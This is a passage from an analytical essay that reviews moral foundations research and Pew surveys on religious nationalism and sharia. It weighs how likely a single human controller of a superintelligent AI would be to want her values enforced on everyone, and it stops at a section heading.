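The result is shakier for other reasons. It rests on only 39 strongly fused liberals. Talaifar and Swann also report a separate sample of 407 Americans in which conservatives scored higher than strongly fused liberals, and in which fusion made no more difference to liberals than to conservatives. They suggest that this sample was too small and too self-selected, because it came from a website where people go to learn about their own morals. The effect remains when they pool all four samples, but it is small. In the one round that measured religiosity for everyone, the effect remained for loyalty and authority after controlling for religiosity, but disappeared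 for purity.

The separate sample also supported the simpler finding that people who feel fused with their country score higher on the binding foundations, whatever their politics. Most liberals are not strongly fused, so liberals and conservatives still differ on average. But a single controller might come from an army, a government or a national AI programme, and people who spend their careers in such places may be unusually attached to their country whichever party they vote for.

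In the third round, 303 people also said whether they would fight someone who insulted the United States, fight someone who threatened a fellow American, or die to save one. Fusion predicted their willingness fairly well. Among equally fused people, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the binding foundations were only about 0.12 of a standard deviation more willing. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the results hint that attachment to the group does more than moral values to make people aggressive on its behalf.

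### Whose authority the questionnaire means

MFQ-2's authority items mention parents, elders, traditional values and a strong leader, but none is about obeying a strike committee or a climate scientist. If people on the left defer to different authorities, the questionnaire will not measure that deference.

Talaifar and Swann describe two studies that support this. Frimer, Gaucher and Schaefer (2014) found that liberals and conservatives value obedience equally when the authority is on their own side. Liberals felt positively about obeying civil rights activists, and conservatives felt positively about obeying commanding officers. Frimer, Tell and Motyl (2017) found a similar pattern for sanctity, which liberals saw in an unpolluted environment and conservatives saw in traditional marriage.

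Talaifar and Swann reply that the two camps mean such different things by these words that it is hard to say they share an attitude. The objection has some merit. Liberals may approve of obeying a civil rights activist only because they support civil rights, in which case their answers express a view about the cause and have little to do with obedience. But the same may be true of conservatives who approve of obeying an officer. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about obeying an authority they recognise when it orders something they dislike.

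A low authority score is poor evidence that someone would be a tolerant ruler. A person with a low score has no great reverence for parents, elders and tradition, but might still expect complete obedience to the authorities they do recognise, as some left-wing rulers have.

### Whether politics shapes morals

Atari and colleagues predicted people's politics from their moral scores, but they could also have predicted moral scores from politics, so the correlation doesn't show which influences the other. According to moral foundations theory, moral intuitions shape politics, so a person who feels strongly about purity and authority finds conservative ideas attractive. Hatemi and colleagues (2019) argued that the influence may run from ideology to moral foundations instead. On their view, a man might join a conservative party because of its tax policy, spend ten years at its meetings, and come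 to feel that respect for the flag is a matter of right and wrong.

The correlations above describe people at a single moment, so they cannot show which of the two accounts is right. Researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly to see whether a change in their morals tends to come before or after a change in their politics. A common cause, such as a religious upbringing, may also push both in the same direction.

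Moral foundations theory is compatible with much of this objection, because it already includes the idea that cultures build different moralities on the same intuitions, and a political party is a sort of small culture. Ideology also can't be the whole explanation, since a child in Bhubaneswar presumably learns that a mourner mustn't eat meat long before she has heard of left and right.

Whether ideology shapes moral values or the reverse hardly matters for the first step, because a controller who values purity today does so whatever the source of that value. The direction matters more for whether she will keep valuing it. If ideology shapes moral values, hers could change when her party changes its position, and a person with sole command of a superintelligent AI would be free to set that position herself.

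### How people imagine the other side

The 2012 study of moral stereotypes suggests that it is an exaggeration to picture a ruler who prizes authority and purity as caring about little else. Graham and colleagues asked 2,212 Americans to complete parts of MFQ-1 as themselves, as a typical liberal would, or as a typical conservative would. People of all political views guessed the direction of the differences correctly but overestimated their size. Averaged over the foundations, the imagined gap between liberals and conservatives was 1.41 points, while the real gap was 0.57. Even the most extreme liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.98 points.

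The imagined conservative's scores, again averaged across the two halves of the questionnaire, were 3.7 for authority and 2.6 for care, which clearly put authority first. Real conservatives scored 3.2 for both. The most conservative people in the sample put authority slightly first, scoring 3.5 for authority and 3.1 for care.

Liberals made the largest errors, mostly by underestimating how much conservatives care about suffering and fairness. Conservatives also underestimated their own side's concern, but by less. The participants were not a representative sample of Americans, but their guesses also looked exaggerated when Graham and colleagues compared them with a national survey of 1,001 people.

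A high score for the binding foundations therefore neither indicates zealotry nor rules it out. An inquisitor who believes she is saving souls could honestly give every statement about compassion the top mark.

### What a controller's politics would tell us

Suppose we know only that a would-be controller stands further to the right than about five in six of her compatriots. If the correlation between being right-wing and valuing authority is .39, and scores on both follow a bell curve, there is about a 66 per cent chance that she values authority more than the average person does. For someone equally far to the left, the chance is about 34 per cent.

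The worry is about people at the top of the scale, where the difference is larger. The right-wing candidate has about a 17 per cent chance of being in the top tenth of her country for valuing authority, compared with between 3 and 4 per cent for the left-wing candidate. She is nearly five times as likely to be in that group, but she is still probably not in it. These estimates treat each candidate as a random draw from people who share her politics, but someone who has fought her way to sole power is not a random draw.

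It would help to know why a right-wing controller is on the right. The 2021 meta-analysis found that the binding foundations are more closely associated with social conservatism than with economic conservatism. We therefore have much less reason to expect a high purity score from a technology executive who votes for the right because of taxes than from a campaigner against divorce. Some people don't fit the left-right scale at all. Graham and colleagues mention research on libertarians, whose moral concerns resemble those of neither the left nor the right.

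We may learn more from the controller's politics about what she wants the state to do than about her values. If she belongs to a party that has promised to ban blasphemy, we learn something about her view of blasphemy laws that we could not learn from any purity score.

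## From holding a value to wanting it enforced

A woman who never drinks because her religion forbids alcohol may think no worse of her neighbours for drinking. Or she may think they are doing wrong but not object when a bar opens across the street. Or she may want the council to close the bar and fine its owner. She follows the norm in all three cases and disapproves of people who break it in the last two, but she wants it enforced only in the third. Wanting enforcement is the second of the five steps.

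People who score high on the binding values of loyalty, authority and purity do not always apply their strictness to others. In *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?*, Kosic, Theodorou and Leone (2025) gave Italians five hypothetical dilemmas, in two studies with 184 and 201 participants. Among people who thought some members of their own group were breaking moral norms, those with stronger binding values were more inclined to choose the moral option themselves. This result does not show what they wanted done about the offenders.

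### Wanting a stricter country

Psychologists call a culture tight if it has strong social norms and punishes people who break them, and loose if it is more permissive. Desired tightness is how strict a person wants their country's norms and sanctions to be, which may differ from how strict they are now. In *The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness* (2022), Di Santo, Gelfand and colleagues tested whether binding values predict desired tightness. They knew of no earlier research on the question.

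In three studies, Italian students filled in the MFQ-1 and rated their country on nine items, each on a scale from 1 to 9. One item ranges from "not permissive enough" to "too permissive", and another from social norms that are too rigid to norms that are too flexible. Higher scores mean wanting a stricter country. The averages in the three studies were between 5.6 and 6.1, a little above the midpoint of 5, although the students placed themselves somewhat left of centre. A mild wish for stricter norms was therefore quite ordinary in these samples.

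In the first study, 332 students answered an online survey. Binding scores correlated .27 with desired tightness, while combined care and fairness scores correlated .13. When Di Santo and colleagues controlled for gender, age, political orientation and the care and fairness scores, binding values still predicted desired tightness, but they uniquely accounted for only about 2.4 per cent of the variation. A student who scored one point higher on the six-point binding scale wanted a country about a quarter of a point stricter on the nine-point tightness scale.

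In the second study, 111 students answered the tightness questions twice, two months apart. Their binding scores from the first survey correlated .50 with the tightness they wanted then and .54 with the tightness they wanted later. Among students who first wanted equally strict norms, those with higher binding scores wanted somewhat stricter ones two months later. This is the paper's best evidence that the values come before the wish for strict norms, but it is not very strong. Nine survey questions measure that wish imperfectly, so controlling for the students' earlier answers does not fully account for what they already wanted.

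The 285 students in the third study, who were recruited online, also answered questions about threats to society. The table shows how each foundation correlated with desired tightness in each study, using the first round of answers for the second study.

| Foundation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | .23 | .48 | .39 |
| Purity | .27 | .47 | .28 |
| Loyalty | .21 | .38 | .17 |
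| Care | .08 | .21 | .13 |
| Fairness | .15 | .04 | .04 |

The correlation between students' combined score on the binding foundations and their preference for a stricter country averages about .33, weighted by the number of students in each study (Di Santo and colleagues give .36). If two students from the same study have different binding scores, the one with the higher score will want the stricter country about 61 times in 100.

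When Di Santo and colleagues pooled all 728 students and entered the five foundations separately, along with the controls, authority was the clearest predictor of desired tightness among the binding foundations. Purity was only just statistically significant, and loyalty added nothing. So we would not expect a devoted patriot with no particular respect for authority to want a stricter country than anyone else. Fairness predicted desired tightness about as strongly as authority did. Di Santo and colleagues urge caution about this result because the foundations overlap so much, but they suggest that people may see rules as a means of ensuring fair treatment.

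The result for fairness points to a gap in the evidence. Desired tightness measures how much people want strict norms in general, and someone could strongly want them without wanting to enforce loyalty, obedience or purity in particular. A student who calls Italy too permissive might be thinking of blasphemy or of tax evasion, and the sample statements don't distinguish between the two. Coronavirus was also a prominent concern during the third study, so some students may have been thinking of masks.

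All the participants were students in one country, whose norms are about as tight as the average in an earlier 33-nation study (6.8 against 6.5). The correlation could be weaker in a very strict country, because the people with the highest binding scores might think the rules were already about right. Di Santo and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out the reverse, that a preference for strict norms leads people to adopt binding values.

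### Opinions about crimes, drugs and culture-war issues

Questions about specific laws and policies get closer to what someone would enforce. Di Santo and colleagues cite Silver and Silver (2017), who found that people who gave binding values more weight tended to see a crime as an offence against society as well as against its victim, which made them favour harsher punishment. Di Santo and colleagues also cite research in which binding values helped to explain why closed-minded people favour punishment as a deterrent.

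This is direct evidence about punishment, which desired tightness measures only loosely. But burglary is already illegal nearly everywhere, and few burglars object to those laws on principle. A person could want longer sentences for burglars without wanting to outlaw anything new. To want enforced uniformity, she would have to want penalties for things that other people regard as their own business.

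*Tracing the threads* (Koleva, Graham and colleagues, 2012) examined 20 culture-war issues in two studies with 24,739 participants. People's scores on the five moral foundations predicted their judgements even after allowing for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. So two people with the same politics who attend services equally often can be expected to disagree about some of these issues if their moral scores differ. Even a very weak influence would show up in a sample that large, so the finding is better evidence that moral values have some influence than that they have a large one. On his blog, The Righteous Mind, Haidt goes further and calls people's sanctity scores a "powerful predictor" of many political attitudes after allowing for where they stand between left and right.

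People may also disapprove of a practice at issue in the culture wars without wanting it banned. Many people think abortion is wrong but would not ban it, and a survey that asks only whether it is wrong cannot distinguish them from those who would.

In *Moral foundations underpinning attitudes toward supervised consumption services across Canada's prairie provinces*, Pijl, Golding and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes toward services where people take illegal drugs under supervision, so that someone can help if they overdose. The state must decide whether to permit these services. In autumn 2022, 2,116 adults in Manitoba, Saskatchewan and Alberta filled in MFQ-1 and said how much they supported the services.

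Purity was the strongest predictor of opposition. With other scores held constant, a person one standard deviation higher on purity was 0.35 of a standard deviation less supportive. For authority the difference was only 0.10, and loyalty made no difference. Higher scores on care and fairness predicted more support, by 0.26 and 0.17 of a standard deviation. Concern about suffering does not reliably override purity, even when the policy is meant to prevent deaths. A respondent who scored one standard deviation above average on both purity and care, and average on everything else, would be slightly less supportive than the average person.

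Some of the opposition was probably practical. While 65 per cent of respondents supported the services in general, only 53 per cent wanted one near their home, and neighbours may worry about discarded needles or the value of their houses. But purity predicted opposition to a local site slightly less strongly than opposition in general. This fits an objection to the services existing anywhere, since purity should have predicted local opposition more strongly if it mattered mainly because people dislike having drug users nearby.

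The five foundations together explained 21 per cent of the variation in general support, beyond what people's circumstances and experience of drugs explained. Purity explained about 6 per cent that no other variable in the analysis could. That figure may be too high, because Pijl and colleagues did not control for political ideology, and conservatives tend to score higher on purity and to be more sceptical of such services. People can also oppose a supervised site without wanting the police to arrest its clients.

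### Binding values and authoritarianism

Some psychologists think that research on the binding foundations has mostly rediscovered a trait now called right-wing authoritarianism, which political psychologists have studied since the Second World War. According to *Sex/Gender Beliefs are Strongly Related to Either Right-Wing Authoritarian Conventionalism or Left-Wing Authoritarian Anti-Conventionalism*, researchers now usually divide the trait into three aspects. Submission is uncritical acceptance of established authorities. Aggression is the view that those authorities should punish troublemakers harshly. Conventionalism is attachment to traditional values, together with the belief that everyone in society should live by them.

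Holding that last belief is almost the same as wanting a way of life enforced. If binding scores largely measure right-wing authoritarianism, we should be much more worried about a controller with high scores.

In *Another Look at Moral Foundations Theory* (2014), Matthew Kugler, John Jost and Sharareh Noorbaloochi asked whether authoritarianism could account for the moral differences between liberals and conservatives. They also measured social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. In effect, they compared liberals and conservatives who had the same scores on both traits. In *An Interview with John Jost by Paul Rosenberg* (2015), Jost reports that the moral differences disappeared in this comparison. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* describes the same result more cautiously, saying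 that the two traits partly explain the differences.

Federico, Weber and colleagues (2013) found a similar division in *Mapping the connections between politics and morality*. Binding values were associated with right-wing authoritarianism and a belief that the world is dangerous, whereas care and fairness were related to attitudes to equality.

Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi, Jost and colleagues later looked for the motives behind binding values in *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* (2020). They surveyed 225 students at New York University and 249 people recruited online. Among the students, binding scores correlated .35 with the need for closure (a dislike of uncertainty and unresolved questions), .28 with anxiety about death, and −.32 with enjoyment of difficult thinking. Empathy did not predict binding scores, but it was the only one of these traits that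 predicted how much students valued care and fairness.

The results were weaker in the online sample, where the same motives, including empathy, explained only 8 per cent of the variation in binding scores, compared with 21 per cent among the students. The correlation with the need for closure also fell, to .18. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues conclude that empathy is negatively associated with binding values, but the association fell just short of statistical significance online and did not appear among the students. Their paper adds to the evidence that binding values come partly from a wish for order and certainty. It does not show that these values are the same thing as authoritarianism, because the study did not measure right-wing authoritarianism.

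Moral foundations theorists reply that their questionnaire captures something older measures miss. In *Mapping the Moral Domain*, Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) argue that the moral domain extends beyond what existing inventories of values cover. Koleva and colleagues' finding partly supports them, since moral scores that merely repeated ideology would not have improved on it. But ideology is not the same as authoritarianism. In *The 12 Item Social and Economic Conservatism Scale (SECS)*, people's self-described ideology accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in right-wing authoritarianism, so controlling for ideology leaves nearly half of that variation unaccounted for.

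Much of this dispute is about whether loyalty, authority and purity deserve to be called moral. Jost objects to treating them as virtues and points out that people have committed many of history's worst atrocities by applying such principles faithfully. Haidt and Graham insist that conservatives who hold them have genuinely moral concerns. Someone facing a fine for blasphemy is unlikely to care whether moral conviction or a need for closure motivated it, but he would care whether people with these values want such fines. Kugler and colleagues' adjustment doesn't help answer that question, because it concerns the gap between liberals and conservatives. They did find that people with higher binding scores supported discrimination more. But Jost says in the interview that only studies of actual discrimination could show whether these intuitions make people discriminate, and that the evidence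 so far is "mainly circumstantial".

### When two questionnaires ask the same thing

A correlation between binding values and authoritarianism is informative only if the two questionnaires cover different things, and some of their items overlap. On MFQ-1, people say whether all children need to learn respect for authority, and how much it matters whether someone conformed to society's traditions. The authoritarianism items quoted in *Neuroanatomical correlates of system-justifying ideologies*, a brain-imaging study, include the statements that established authorities are generally right and that old-fashioned values still show the best way to live. Someone who endorses the MFQ-1 items is likely to agree with these statements too, so we learn little when they do.

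The authoritarianism items about aggression have no counterpart among the binding items quoted here. One is the claim that the country will be destroyed unless people "smash the perversions eating away at our moral fibre". Another, in the short version used for the conservatism scale, is that people must follow God's laws on abortion, pornography and marriage and that violations must be punished.

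If authoritarianism predicts support for punishment better than binding values do, that is partly because some items on the authoritarianism scale are about punishment. Authoritarianism also accounts for conservatives' higher binding scores. A critic can take this to mean that the binding foundations are really authoritarianism, while a moral foundations theorist can answer that the authoritarianism scale measures binding values plus a desire to punish. The statistics fit both interpretations. A better test would leave out every authoritarianism item that mentions punishing people or making them conform, and see whether the remaining items are still better than binding scores at predicting which laws people support.

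A milder version of the problem affects Di Santo and colleagues' results, because valuing tradition and authority is already close to wanting strong social norms. Purity is a fairer test because its wording overlaps less with that of tightness. On its own, purity correlated with desired tightness almost as strongly as authority did. But once the pooled analysis controlled for authority and the other variables, purity accounted for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation, compared with 1.9 per cent for authority, where overlapping wording is more likely to have created the link.

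### When shared norms seem threatened

The political psychologist Karen Stenner's account of authoritarianism avoids part of this circularity. In *The Authoritarian Dynamic* (2005), she describes it as a lasting disposition to prefer unity and sameness to individual freedom and difference. She measures it by asking which qualities matter most in a child, such as obedience or thinking for oneself. Those questions don't mention punishment, minorities or politics, so their wording doesn't guarantee that the answers will predict intolerance. They still overlap with MFQ-1, which also has a question about children's respect for authority.

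On Stenner's account, the disposition does little harm while people feel that their society is united. It turns into intolerance when they perceive a threat to the norms that hold society together, such as hopelessly divided public opinion or untrustworthy leaders. Suppose that, on an invented ten-point scale of intolerance, a person with the disposition scores 4 in calm times and a person without it scores 3. If both then perceive such a threat, the first might rise to 8 while the second stays at 3. A survey in calm times would show almost no connection between the disposition and intolerance. Haidt's blog post *The Key to Trump is Stenner's Authoritarianism* uses her theory to explain Donald Trump's appeal.

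Di Santo and colleagues' third study also involved threat, but it tested whether binding values link worry to wanting a stricter country. Students rated their concern about seven threats, including terrorism, unemployment, immigration and coronavirus. Each extra point of worry went with 0.167 of a point more on the binding scale, and each extra binding point went with 0.265 of a point more desired tightness, meaning a wish for a stricter country. Di Santo and colleagues multiplied the two figures to estimate the indirect link between worry and desired tightness, which was a tiny 0.044 of a point on a nine-point scale.

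They also tested the opposite order, in which binding values make people feel threatened and the threat makes them want strictness. The estimate was 0.030 and not statistically significant, but it is too close to 0.044 to justify much confidence in either order. Stenner's theory instead predicts that threat changes some people a great deal and others hardly at all.

Better evidence that threat can change values comes from events that respondents did not choose. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues describe a study that compared two nationally representative British samples, one surveyed shortly before the July 2005 London bombings and the other shortly after. People in the later sample valued loyalty more and fairness less, and were more prejudiced against Muslims and immigrants.

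If Stenner is right, a calm interview with a would-be controller is a poor guide to how she would behave when she felt her society was falling apart. Great power might protect her from terrorists and economic crises, but someone with this disposition is threatened by disagreement itself, which would continue as long as she allowed it.

### Moral conviction about anything at all

People can be intolerant without any special regard for authority or purity. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong. In 2005, she and her colleagues Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue wanted more distance from anyone who disagreed, in personal life and elsewhere. This held even after accounting for how extreme their opinions were and how important those opinions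 were to them. When people with opposing views discussed an issue they saw as moral, they were less cooperative and found it harder to agree on a procedure for settling it.

People can hold moral convictions about issues that don't involve a binding value, and people on the left hold them too. Someone who thinks eating meat is murder may be as unwilling to live next to a butcher as a devout person is to live next to a bar. But Skitka's findings are mostly about wanting distance from people, which is very different from wanting them punished.

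Skitka's work suggests that binding values have a more limited role, which is to determine what a person has moral convictions about. Someone who doesn't care about purity will probably have no moral view of her neighbour's diet or sex life, so she has no view to enforce. Someone who puts purity first sees many more private acts as right or wrong, and she might one day want to forbid any she thinks wrong. Whether she does may depend more on her disposition and how threatened she feels than on how highly she values purity.

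### How much the values explain

In the Italian data, binding values account for about 11 per cent of the variation in how strict people want their country to be. Adjusting for measurement error in the questionnaires raises this to about 17 per cent. Controlling for politics, age, gender, and concern for care and fairness lowers it to about 4 per cent, the same as the separate contribution of political orientation. The lower figure may understate the influence of binding values, because if they shape people's politics, controlling for politics removes some of that influence. The higher figure includes the effects of anything that accompanies binding values, including authoritarianism, which Di Santo and colleagues did not measure. Most of the wish for strictness must have other sources, and the part that comes from binding values could be very small.

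Suppose a controller is in the top tenth of her country for binding values. If the correlation of .33 applies to her and scores follow a bell curve, she has about a 23 per cent chance of also being in the top tenth for desired tightness, compared with 10 per cent for someone picked at random. The average Italian student scored 5.9 for desired tightness on the scale from 1 to 9. Those in the top tenth for binding values would average about 6.5, so they would want only a slightly stricter country than their classmates do.

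## Rules for members or rules for everyone

A person who wants strict norms for her own people may not care what anyone else does, even her neighbors. Whether she cares is the third of the five steps, and it would matter more than the first two for most people under a single controller. Suppose the controller is an Orthodox Jew who wants the state to make every Jew keep the dietary laws. About one person in 500 is Jewish, so she could enforce the laws perfectly and leave the other 499 to eat as they do now. If she thought everyone should give up pork, the same strictness would affect all 500.

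A rule has member scope if its supporters mean it to bind only the members of a group, and universal scope if they mean it to bind everyone. Loyalty, authority and purity bind people into groups, so we might expect their rules to have member scope. Rules about loyalty often do. Someone who agrees with the MFQ-2 statement that everyone should defend their country wants the French to fight for France and Russians to fight for Russia, but need not want Russians to be loyal to France. Respect for parents also usually means respect for one's own parents. Rules about purity less obviously have member scope. For example, the MFQ-1 statement that people should not do disgusting things doesn't specify which people.

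### Kosher food and blasphemy

A moral code can contain both rules for its members and rules for everyone. Pew Research Center's 2025 report *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* describes laws in halakha, or Jewish law, about how Jews pray, work, dress and eat. These laws don't bind gentiles, who may eat prawns, for example, though Jews may not. But Jewish tradition also has a short list of laws for all humanity, the Noahide laws, one of which forbids blasphemy.

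A state ban on blasphemy normally applies to everyone, because it is meant to protect something sacred from insult, and an unbeliever can insult it as easily as a believer can. International Christian Concern's *Pew Research Center Shares New Insight on State of Christianity in Indonesia* (2024) reports that Indonesia's anti-blasphemy laws are increasingly used against religious minorities. The organisation campaigns for persecuted Christians, so it is not neutral, but its staff visited a man who had been imprisoned under these laws.

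Some rules are harder to classify. A religious fast binds only believers, but if the authorities close every restaurant in daylight hours to spare them temptation, the rule also restricts unbelievers, who can't buy lunch there even though nobody has ordered them to fast.

### Religious nationalism in 35 countries

For the Pew report, Silver, Evans and colleagues (2025) used surveys of nearly 55,000 adults, conducted between January and May 2024. They asked four questions about each country's historically predominant religion:

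- How important is belonging to this religion for truly sharing the national identity?
- How important is it that the national leader shares your religious beliefs?
- How much influence should the religion's sacred text have on the country's laws?
- If the text and the will of the people conflict, which should have more influence? (Only people who wanted the text to have at least a fair amount of influence answered this.)

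Silver and colleagues count people as religious nationalists if they belong to the predominant religion, answer "very important" to the first two questions, want the text to have at least a fair amount of influence, and put it above the will of the people. They could apply this definition in 35 of the 36 countries. The table shows the results for ten of those countries, as percentages of all adults.

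| Country | Religious nationalists | Would put the sacred text above the will of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 46 | 66 |
| Bangladesh | 45 | 77 |
| Malaysia | 38 | 58 |
| Kenya | 32 | 63 |
| Brazil | 13 | 53 |
| Israel | 9 | 18 |
| United States | 6 | 28 |
| Canada | 3 | 12 |
| Germany | under 1 | 5 |
| Sweden | under 1 | 3 |

Religious nationalists are not a majority in any country, partly because the definition requires a strong answer to all four questions. Many more people would let a sacred text override the will of the people. The text was the Quran in Indonesia, Bangladesh and Malaysia, Jewish scripture in Israel, and the Bible in the other six countries. Turkey is overwhelmingly Muslim, but only 17 per cent of Turks would put the Quran first.

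People who want scripture to override the voters do not necessarily want to impose their religion on outsiders, even though national laws normally apply to everyone in the country. Scripture may itself prescribe different rules for believers and others, and much of what it forbids, such as murder and theft, is already illegal almost everywhere. Some outsiders even want the majority's text to prevail. In Brazil, 38 per cent of people with no religion would put the Bible above the will of the people. Outsiders elsewhere are much less willing. In India, 10 per cent of Muslims would put Hindu teachings first, compared with 42 per cent of Hindus.

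The question about national identity is ambiguous too. A woman who thinks that only Muslims are truly Indonesian might want to convert her Christian neighbours, or she might just regard them as less Indonesian. Even people who meet the full definition of a religious nationalist disagree about what the state should do. According to Pew Research Center, 53 per cent of religious nationalists in the United States want the federal government to declare Christianity the official religion, while 40 per cent want it only to promote Christian values, and neither policy would require anyone to go to church.

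### Law for Muslims and law of the land

Silver and colleagues also asked Muslims in six countries whether they favoured making sharia, or Islamic law, "the official law for Muslims" in their country. The share in favour was 93 per cent in Malaysia, 90 in Bangladesh, 88 in Indonesia, 76 in Nigeria, 46 in Israel and 32 in Turkey. Among Israeli Jews, 34 per cent favoured making halakha, or Jewish law, the state law for Jews, and 59 per cent opposed it.

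Both questions are about law for the respondent's own religious group, so neither measures a wish to impose that law on others. Two Bangladeshi Muslims could both answer yes even if one wants Hindus to live under sharia and the other wants them to keep their own customs.

This restriction is easy to overlook. In 2022, Pew Research Center asked Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia about making sharia the official law of the land, and 86 per cent in Malaysia and 64 per cent in Indonesia were in favour. The Diplomat (2025) compares these figures with the higher ones from 2024 and suggests that secularism may be waning. But someone who wants sharia for Muslims and not for Christians might say no to the 2022 question and yes to the restricted 2024 one. Support in Indonesia could therefore have risen by 24 points without anyone changing their mind. Opinion may also have shifted in those two years,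 but part of the rise could be because many Indonesian Muslims want sharia to apply only to Muslims.

International Christian Concern makes a different mistake with the 2022 result when it says that two-thirds of Indonesia's Muslims want sharia to govern all aspects of life and society. The survey didn't define what a legal code based on sharia would include.

### Sharia for non-Muslims

In 2011 and 2012, interviewers for Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013) asked Muslims who wanted sharia as the law of the land whether it should apply to all citizens or only to Muslims. In five of the 21 countries with results (Egypt, Kyrgyzstan, Afghanistan, Jordan and Indonesia), at least half said it should apply to all citizens. The median across the 21 countries was 39 per cent.

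The table gives percentages for ten countries. The third column of figures is the product of the first two, and it estimates the share of all Muslims in each country who wanted sharia and wanted it to apply to everyone.

| Country | Favour sharia as law of the land | Supporters who would apply it to all citizens | All Muslims who want both | Supporters who favour the death penalty for leaving Islam |
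|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 99 | 61 | 60 | 79 |
| Egypt | 74 | 74 | 55 | 86 |
| Jordan | 71 | 58 | 41 | 82 |
| Indonesia | 72 | 50 | 36 | 18 |
| Malaysia | 86 | 41 | 35 | 62 |
| Iraq | 91 | 38 | 35 | 42 |
| Bangladesh | 82 | 39 | 32 | 44 |
| Pakistan | 84 | 34 | 29 | 76 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 35 | 62 | 22 | 14 |
| Turkey | 12 | 43 | 5 | 17 |

Afghanistan and Egypt were the only two of the 21 countries where more than half of all Muslims wanted sharia for everyone. People who want religious law also don't reliably want it for outsiders. Support for sharia was much higher in Pakistan than in Kyrgyzstan, but supporters in Kyrgyzstan were nearly twice as likely to want it to cover non-Muslims.

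The second column is close to what the five-step calculation needs, the probability of the third step given the second. A figure of around 40 per cent for the middle country suggests that universal scope is common but not automatic among people who want religious law. Applying that figure to a controller of another faith, or to one who cared about the nation and not about God, would be rash. The question also covered sharia only for fellow citizens, while most of a single controller's outsiders would be foreigners.

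Many people who favoured sharia also approved of religious freedom. In Pakistan, Pew Research Center found that three-quarters of Muslims thought non-Muslims were very free to practise their religion, and 96 per cent of those called this good. Pew says the two views are compatible partly because most Pakistani supporters of sharia would apply it only to Muslims. People may also tend to approve of whatever arrangement they think they have. In Egypt, 18 per cent of Muslims thought non-Muslims were not free to practise their faith, and about two-thirds of that group said this was good.

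Interviewers collected these answers about fifteen years ago, soon after the first uprisings of the Arab Spring. The survey left out Saudi Arabia and Iran. *Intolerance of non-Muslim political rights and engagement in political violence* (2024) addresses a related question, using opinion data from 11 Arab countries on whether Muslims interpret Islam as requiring inferior political rights for non-Muslims. This measures support for inequality, which is different from support for imposing a way of life, since a ruler could deny Christians the vote and still let them marry, eat and worship as they please.

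The 2022 survey's question about same-sex marriage is better evidence of support for rules that bind everyone. In that survey, 95 per cent of Indonesians, 82 per cent of Malaysians and 69 per cent of Sri Lankans opposed legal same-sex marriage. Such a marriage law covers people of every faith, so large majorities in these countries are willing to apply at least one restrictive rule about sex and marriage to everyone. But refusing to register a marriage is milder than punishing the couple.

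### The Ottoman millets

For centuries the Muslim sultans of the Ottoman Empire let the larger non-Muslim communities, mainly Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews, run many of their own affairs under their own laws. Historians call this the millet system, after a Turkish word for such a community, though they disagree about how systematic it was before the nineteenth century. A Jewish couple in Salonica could marry and divorce under Jewish law and take an inheritance dispute to a rabbinical court.

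The communities were not equal. Non-Muslims paid a special tax, needed permission to build places of worship, and at times had to wear distinctive clothes. Islamic courts gave non-Muslims' testimony against Muslims little or no weight. Christians could convert to Islam, but Muslims who converted to Christianity risked execution until the 1840s. For long periods, officials also took boys from Christian villages, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers or administrators. Nineteenth-century reforms promised equality, with mixed success.

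The system protected communities better than it protected individuals. An Orthodox Christian who quarrelled with his church still depended on it to marry him, and leaving it usually meant joining another recognised community.

Even so, the millets show that a ruler can be sure of his own religion, and build a state around it, without making everyone follow it. The sultans' restraint may have had little to do with principle, since they needed the taxes and would have found mass conversion expensive. An AI might remove such constraints. Separate religious law also survives in some non-Muslim states. According to Pew's report on the 2022 survey, Muslims in four southern provinces of Thailand can use Islamic law for family disputes, and Singapore has a Sharia Court for family cases.

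### How a rule for members can reach outsiders

Limiting rules to members protects outsiders only if the controller agrees that they are outsiders. She may count all of humanity as her group. Christianity and Islam both invite everyone to join, and a missionary may think of unbelievers as future members. A political ideology that claims to speak for the workers of the world can also treat people everywhere as members. Ruling the whole world could also turn foreigners into members even if the controller's beliefs stayed the same. If she thinks the law should bind all citizens and then makes everyone a citizen of one state, the law would bind everyone.

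She may also treat people who leave, or who never really belonged, as members breaking the rules. Pakistan is the clearest example in the 2013 figures. Only 34 per cent of sharia's supporters there would apply it to non-Muslims, but 76 per cent favoured the death penalty for people who leave Islam. Disapproval of leaving is not limited to Muslims. Religion Unplugged's *Religion And National Identity Linked In Southeast Asian Countries* reports that at least two-thirds of Buddhists in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Thailand called conversion away from their faith unacceptable.

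People who never leave can be in the same position. About nine in ten Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) and Dati (religious) Jews in Israel want halakha to be state law for Jews. Only 4 per cent of Hiloni (secular) Jews agree, and 70 per cent strongly oppose it. The proposed law would apply only to members, but a secular Jew would be subject to it because of his birth, whatever he believes.

Dissenters within a faith are also at risk, particularly from a controller who thinks the faith has only one correct interpretation. In the 2013 report, 67 per cent of Afghan Muslims said sharia has a single interpretation, while 72 per cent of Tunisian Muslims said it has several. A controller who believed in a single interpretation might leave Christians alone but still force one version of Islam on a very large number of Muslims.

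Finally, she may believe that one person's impurity endangers everybody. In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, plague strikes all of Thebes because a killer is living there unpunished. The Byzantine emperor Justinian justified a sixth-century law against blasphemy and sex between men by warning that such offences cause famine, earthquakes and plague. Someone who believes this has no reason to exempt outsiders, because their sins could destroy her city just as her own could. She might still allow them their own beliefs and diet wherever she thought these harmless to others. The Pew questions don't measure how many people hold this belief today.

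### Whether binding values have content of their own

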